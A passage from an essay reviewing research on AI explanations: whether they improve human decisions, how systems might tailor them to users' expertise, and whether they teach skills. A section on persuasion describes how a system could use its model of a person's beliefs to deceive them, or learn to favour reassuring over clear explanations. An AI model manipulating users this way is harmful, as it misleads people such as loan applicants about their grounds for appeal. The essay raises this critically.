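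In an earlier study, *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues gave physicians, including radiologists, some wrong advice. This advice significantly lowered their accuracy, whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the resistance they found among physicians conflicts with earlier studies in which AI misled medical experts outside dermatology.

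Many experiments also use an AI that is more accurate than the participants, so anything that makes people follow it will improve their results. Bansal and colleagues avoided this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) by using an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. The participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered LSAT questions. With the AI's help they did better than they or the AI did alone, but explanations did not increase that gain. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

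By this standard, the gains in the medical experiments are less impressive. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists who had its help. Lay people were 75.8% accurate with help from an AI that was right about 83% of the photographs. Both groups would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the AI, so their results can't show that explanations helped people add their own judgement to its answers.

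The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference.

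That finding weakens the general claim that explanations improve decisions, but doesn't mean they have no effect. Persuasive explanations can help in some cases and hurt in others, leaving overall performance little changed. Most of these experiments also predate the language models that now write explanations.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were more accurate than the AI by themselves, the combination usually did better than either alone, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. A job title such as "physician" is therefore a poor guide to how someone will use advice. The same doctor may improve a weak model's answers about a familiar disease but worsen a strong model's answers about a rare one.

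## Whether systems should adapt explanations to each user

A job title is a poor guide to what someone needs from an explanation. A system could instead estimate what each user knows and adjust, let users choose, or give everyone the same well-made explanation. Estimates can be wrong, and choosing takes effort, but a single explanation will repeat what some readers already know and be too hard for others to follow.

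### Correcting the user's picture of the system

The most precise way to adapt an explanation is to cover only what the user has wrong. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) calls this model reconciliation and applies it to robots and other systems that make plans. In one example, a robot called Fetch has to carry a block to another place. It may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its body before moving, so it plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. Tucking the arm looks like a wasted step to someone who doesn't know that the robot could topple.

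Model reconciliation works like this:

1. The system has a model of the task, which covers the starting position, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. It also has an estimate of the user's version of that model.
2. It finds the cheapest plan under its own model.
3. It checks whether this plan is also the cheapest under the user's version. If so, there is nothing to explain.
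4. If not, it tries out corrections to the user's version and looks for the smallest set that would make the plan the cheapest.
5. It tells the user those corrections and nothing else.

If H is the user's version and E is a set of corrections, then E explains a plan when

cost of the plan under H + E = lowest cost of any plan under H + E

A user of the Fetch robot needs only one correction, that moving requires a tucked arm. But this explanation stops working if the user later hears that moving also requires a lowered body. They will expect a separate step to lower it, because they don't know that tucking the arm does this. A longer explanation gives two facts, that moving requires a lowered body and that tucking the arm lowers it. It holds whatever else the user learns, so it would be better for someone who will keep working with the robot.

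The same idea could help with the refused loan. Suppose the applicant thinks a late payment lowers her score by 0.5 points instead of 1.5. By her calculation she scores 1, and the lender should have approved her. She needs to know the correct penalty for a late payment. Suppose the loan officer knows the rule but thinks the applicant owes $10,000 instead of $20,000, which would give her a score of 0 and a loan. The officer needs only the correct debt. A rating of each person's expertise would not have revealed either mistake.

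Finding out what the user believes is difficult. TAILOR needed this information as input, and the conversational teacher that Kim and colleagues propose would have to guess it. Sreedharan and colleagues also assume that users would pick the best plan under their own version, though they accept that people aren't perfectly rational. Corrections also have to use terms the user understands, which is easy for a robot's list of actions or the lender's rule but much harder for a neural network.

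### Guessing expertise from a query

A cruder but more widely usable approach is to estimate how much the user knows about the question they have just asked. Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, do this with the wording of the question and the way the person types it. Their system works as follows:

1. It records when the user presses and releases each key.
2. For each word, it calculates how long the user held the keys and how long the gaps between them were, along with typing speed and the number of deletions.
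3. It gives these figures and the question to a language model, together with ten of the same user's earlier questions and the level of expertise the user reported for each.
4. The language model assigns one of five levels, from novice to expert.
5. A second prompt tells a language model to match its detail, terminology and complexity to that level.

The way a user types can help a system judge their skill when the wording of their question is misleading. One computer science student asked to be told everything about two methods of scheduling tasks. The model classed the student as a novice who wanted an overview, based on the wording alone. But the student had typed the technical terms quickly and without corrections, and the full system, which also took typing into account, correctly chose "expert".

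The data came from 40 students, who asked 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business and rated their own expertise on each one. The table shows how far, on average, different estimates were from those ratings. The figure for always guessing "novice" can be calculated from the number of questions at each level.

| Basis of the estimate | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|
| Strongest earlier method tested | 1.16 |
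| Always guessing "novice" | about 0.95 |
| Typing alone | 0.79 |
| Wording alone | 0.49 |
| Wording and typing | 0.40 |

Adding keystroke data to wording reduced the error of Park and colleagues' system by about 18%. This is a better measure of what the keystrokes contribute than the 65.7% reduction they emphasise, which is relative to an earlier method that did worse than calling everyone a novice. The system did worse when its ten examples came from other people, as they would have to for a new user.

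Typing speed is a flawed way to judge a user's skill. Park and colleagues warn that it can reflect tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment. An expert with an injured hand, for example, could get answers meant for a beginner. Park and colleagues also warn that typing patterns might identify a person.

### Asking users instead

A system can avoid most of these problems by asking users their level. In a follow-up, 16 of the students rated three versions of answers to questions they had asked earlier. Answers with no tailoring scored 3.59 out of 5, answers tailored to the inferred level scored 3.98, and answers tailored to the level the student had reported scored 4.01. The last two scores did not differ significantly, so inferring the level from keystrokes saved students from rating themselves but didn't produce answers they liked better than those based on their own ratings.

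Adapting explanations automatically has some value because it saves users from having to report their expertise or choose settings. The students' ratings of their own expertise changed from one subtopic to the next and even within a session, so asking them once at the start wouldn't have been enough. Users may also ignore settings, as MYCIN's users mostly did.

People may also be poor judges of what they want. Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, asked 32 people to rate an explanation of a plan for robots and a worker on a construction site. The participants then chose the level of detail, tone and format they preferred, and rated a new explanation written to those choices. Each person gave three ratings, one for each quality:

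| Group | Ratings that rose | Ratings that stayed the same | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 AI experts | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| 13 non-experts | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 experts in finance or management | 3 | 2 | 7 |

Non-experts lowered their ratings almost as often as they raised them after getting the explanation they had asked for. The language model may have followed their choices badly, or they may not have known what they would like until they saw it. The groups were small. Also, nobody rated a second explanation that ignored their choices, so even the rise in AI experts' ratings could partly reflect a preference for the newer text.

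A system could also combine the two approaches by showing its guess and letting the user change it. Changing it would take one click, and users would know that the system was guessing.

### Whether tailored texts fit their readers

Correctly estimating a user's skill helps only if the system can write for that level. Vázquez and colleagues had a language model write 72 explanations of robot plans, in construction and agriculture, for three kinds of reader: AI experts, experts in finance or administration, and non-experts. Five academics with computer science backgrounds then guessed the intended reader of each explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time for construction and 62.4% for agriculture, compared with 33.3% expected from random guessing.

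The 49.8% shows that computer scientists could somewhat recognise the tailoring. It doesn't show that half of the explanations suited their intended readers, because those readers weren't the judges. The computer scientists had the most trouble with the explanations for non-experts, identifying 36.7% of them for construction and 23.3% for agriculture. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that technical terms in the underlying plans, such as "Pareto optimality", made these texts look as if they were for specialists. If so, the explanations often weren't plain enough for the readers who most needed plain language.

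*ELI-Why* (2025) found a similar weakness in experiments with learners. GPT-4 struggled to match explanations to people's educational backgrounds, and its explanations were often uninformative, especially for advanced learners. In automated tests of several model families, explanations meant for different school grades were often about equally complex. Newer models may do better, but developers can't assume that telling a model to write for a graduate will produce an explanation a graduate can learn from.

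Lamb (2026), in *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, tested an app on ten invented doctors' notes. The app uses GPT-4o to rewrite notes for children, teenagers, adults or carers, in a tone the user selects. On average, the rewriting lowered the reading level from about US school grade 10.6 to 7.6. The texts differed by audience, with the reading level falling by 4.25 grades in the versions for children and by 1.80 in those for adults.

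Fifty-four adults compared doctors' original notes with rewritten ones and preferred the rewritten version in 70% of their responses. They answered 98.1% of factual questions correctly, but they had seen both versions, so the score doesn't show that rewriting helped them understand. Because the comparison was with the doctor's note, the preference could be for plain language in general. To show that tailoring helps, Lamb would need to compare the tailored versions with a single plain version for everyone.

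Readers may dislike text written for a different audience. The adults liked the versions for children and teenagers least, scoring them 3.46 and 3.41 out of 5, compared with 4.07 or more for the three written for adults. Lamb thinks the adults may have found the simpler style unsuitable or even infantilising for serious subjects. The medical conditions also differed, so style may not fully explain the lower scores.

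Fifteen health professionals, including medical writers and clinicians, reviewed ten of the rewritten notes. They raised a safety concern in 19 of 150 reviews, or 12.7%. In eight of these, reviewers worried that simplification could make a condition seem less serious, and in six, the app had added general advice that wasn't in the note. A reassuring explanation of a patient's falls, written for a carer, drew the most concerns. Tone and simplicity can therefore change what a reader concludes even when most of the facts are still there.

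### How much lay users differ

Some researchers doubt that users differ enough to make adapting explanations worthwhile. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, recruited 149 people online to check comments that an AI had labelled toxic or non-toxic. LIME highlighted the ten words that mattered most to each label. Participants had 20 minutes to review as many of 100 comments as they could, then took a 15-point test on how the system worked.

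Nimmo and colleagues looked at age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. Only age and openness to new ideas were related to actual understanding, and people who were older or more open scored lower. People ten years older scored about 0.6 points lower on average. None of the factors predicted how much people engaged with the explanations. The researchers conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and that research on personalised explanations may be heading down a "rabbit hole". They suspect that researchers study traits such as age and gender partly because recruitment platforms supply the data.

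Even the two positive results are hard to use. The short questionnaire measures openness less reliably than other traits. The test covered the interface as well as the model, so older participants may have had trouble with the software. And as Nimmo and colleagues point out, nobody yet knows what kind of explanation would help older people more.

The study is much weaker evidence about expertise, because it included hardly any experts. Participants rated their experience with AI from 0 to 10. None went above 6, and about 95% were between 1 and 4. Each extra point of experience was associated with a score 0.13 points lower, but the plausible range is from about 0.6 lower to 0.3 higher. If that trend continued, someone with six more points of experience could score anywhere from 3.5 points lower to 1.9 points higher. The study provides no evidence about domain expertise, because the task was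 meant to require none.

Everyone also saw the same kind of explanation, so the study could not show whether beginners and experts would benefit from different kinds. Suppose both groups score 10 with highlighted words, but beginners would score 12 with a counterfactual and experts would score 12 with a full list of weights. Experience would then be unrelated to the scores in this study, even though tailoring would help both groups. To test whether tailoring helps, researchers would have to give each group more than one kind of explanation.

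Nimmo and colleagues accept that a data scientist and a regulator may need different explanations, but they want researchers to study broad groups like these before finer differences between individuals. They also doubt that people would fill in a long questionnaire to get a better explanation unless they used the system regularly. That seems right for someone refused a loan, but a loan officer would have more reason to fill one in.

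### Telling people less, or persuading them more

Underestimating someone's knowledge can do more harm than overestimating it. If the lender sends the applicant a formula she can't follow, she can ask for help. But if the lender takes her for a novice and sends one sentence about late payments, she may never learn that she would have been approved with $10,000 less debt, because she probably won't know to ask.

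This is a reason to adapt the wording and order of an explanation more freely than its content. The applicant could get the sentence about late payments first, with the full list of factors and the counterfactuals one click away. An accountant who applies for the same loan could see the figures first. Both would have access to the same facts, so a wrong guess about either user might slow them down but wouldn't weaken an appeal.

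Tailoring can also make an explanation more persuasive without making it more informative. Xu and colleagues call for explanations tailored to users' expertise, yet in their experiment the lay people given fluent justifications were the most easily misled. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a system can use a model of someone's beliefs to deceive as well as inform them. The lender's software could predict which reason the applicant is least likely to question and give that one first.

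Vázquez and colleagues built a system that chooses the detail, tone and format with the highest expected acceptance, based partly on which explanations similar users have accepted or rejected. People may accept an explanation because it is clear, short or reassuring. A system that learns from acceptance alone can't distinguish these reasons, so it may favor short or reassuring explanations over clear ones even if nobody intends it to.

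Developers' rules for their models address part of this problem. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, aims for models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. Those needs can conflict. A lender that builds a service on such a model might want applicants to accept refusals quietly, while an applicant wants grounds for an appeal. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use system messages (standing instructions to the model) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It also says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue. The promise about system messages does not cover the lender's service, so applicants would need a similar promise from the lender.

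### Fitting present skill or building it

A system that always matches a novice's level may do little to help the novice become an expert. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tried to build skill by aiming explanations at the mistake a person was likely to make. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One was Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The explanations came about as follows:

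1. A model trained on an expert's choices picks the best exercise for Natalie, which is pilates.
2. A second model, trained on the choices of lay people who had no help, predicts the most likely wrong answer, which is resistance training.
3. The system compares the two. Resistance training is better for muscle, but pilates is better for flexibility.
4. GPT-4 turns this comparison into a short text, which tells the participant what many people would choose and why pilates suits Natalie better.

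An ordinary explanation, by contrast, listed everything in favour of pilates. Another version compared the AI's choice with a random alternative, and a fourth compared it with the answer the participant had just given. The analysis covered 628 people, who each made five decisions alone, then 14 with one kind of support or none, then five more alone. The AI was right in ten of the 14. The table shows average accuracy, with the last column adjusted for how well people did at the start.

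| Support | Accuracy during the 14 decisions | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a likely mistake | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 57% | 43% |

People who had read about the likely mistake did significantly better afterwards than those given ordinary explanations (p = 0.02), while accuracy during the supported decisions did not differ significantly between the groups. The gain was modest, amounting to 0.4 of a question on a five-question test, but it came from only 14 examples.

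It is less clear whether the benefit came from predicting the mistake. People who saw a contrast with a random alternative scored 41% afterwards, not significantly lower than 47% (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues note that most of the random alternatives were fairly sensible, which may have narrowed the gap.

The results also don't show that each user needs a separate explanation. The second model predicted what people in general would choose, so everyone in that group got the same text about Natalie. The contrast with a person's own answer was more individual, but it had no clear advantage over the ordinary explanation or the contrast with a common mistake. It also left people feeling less competent and less free to decide. Buçinca and colleagues expect a model of each person's thinking to work better still, but they didn't test one. For now, their experiment supports writing one explanation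 around a common mistake more than it supports profiling individuals.

The explanations also did not protect people from the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time, whether they saw the ordinary explanation or the one that contrasted the AI's answer with a likely mistake. In those cases the alternative was also wrong, and usually worse, which made the AI's answer look good.

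How much people learned had no correlation with how competent they felt, and a very weak negative correlation with how much they enjoyed the task (−0.09). ExPerT's benefits are improvements in satisfaction. A developer who adjusts explanations until users are most satisfied could therefore miss the ones that teach them most.

Whether teaching is worthwhile depends on what the person will do next. A trainee loan officer will judge thousands of applications, some of them when the model is unavailable or wrong, and would gain a lot from explanations built around the mistakes trainees usually make. An applicant who has been refused a loan wants to know why and what she can do about it, and has little need to learn credit scoring. It matters whether the trainee's learning lasts, but Buçinca and colleagues tested people only in the same session in which they learned.
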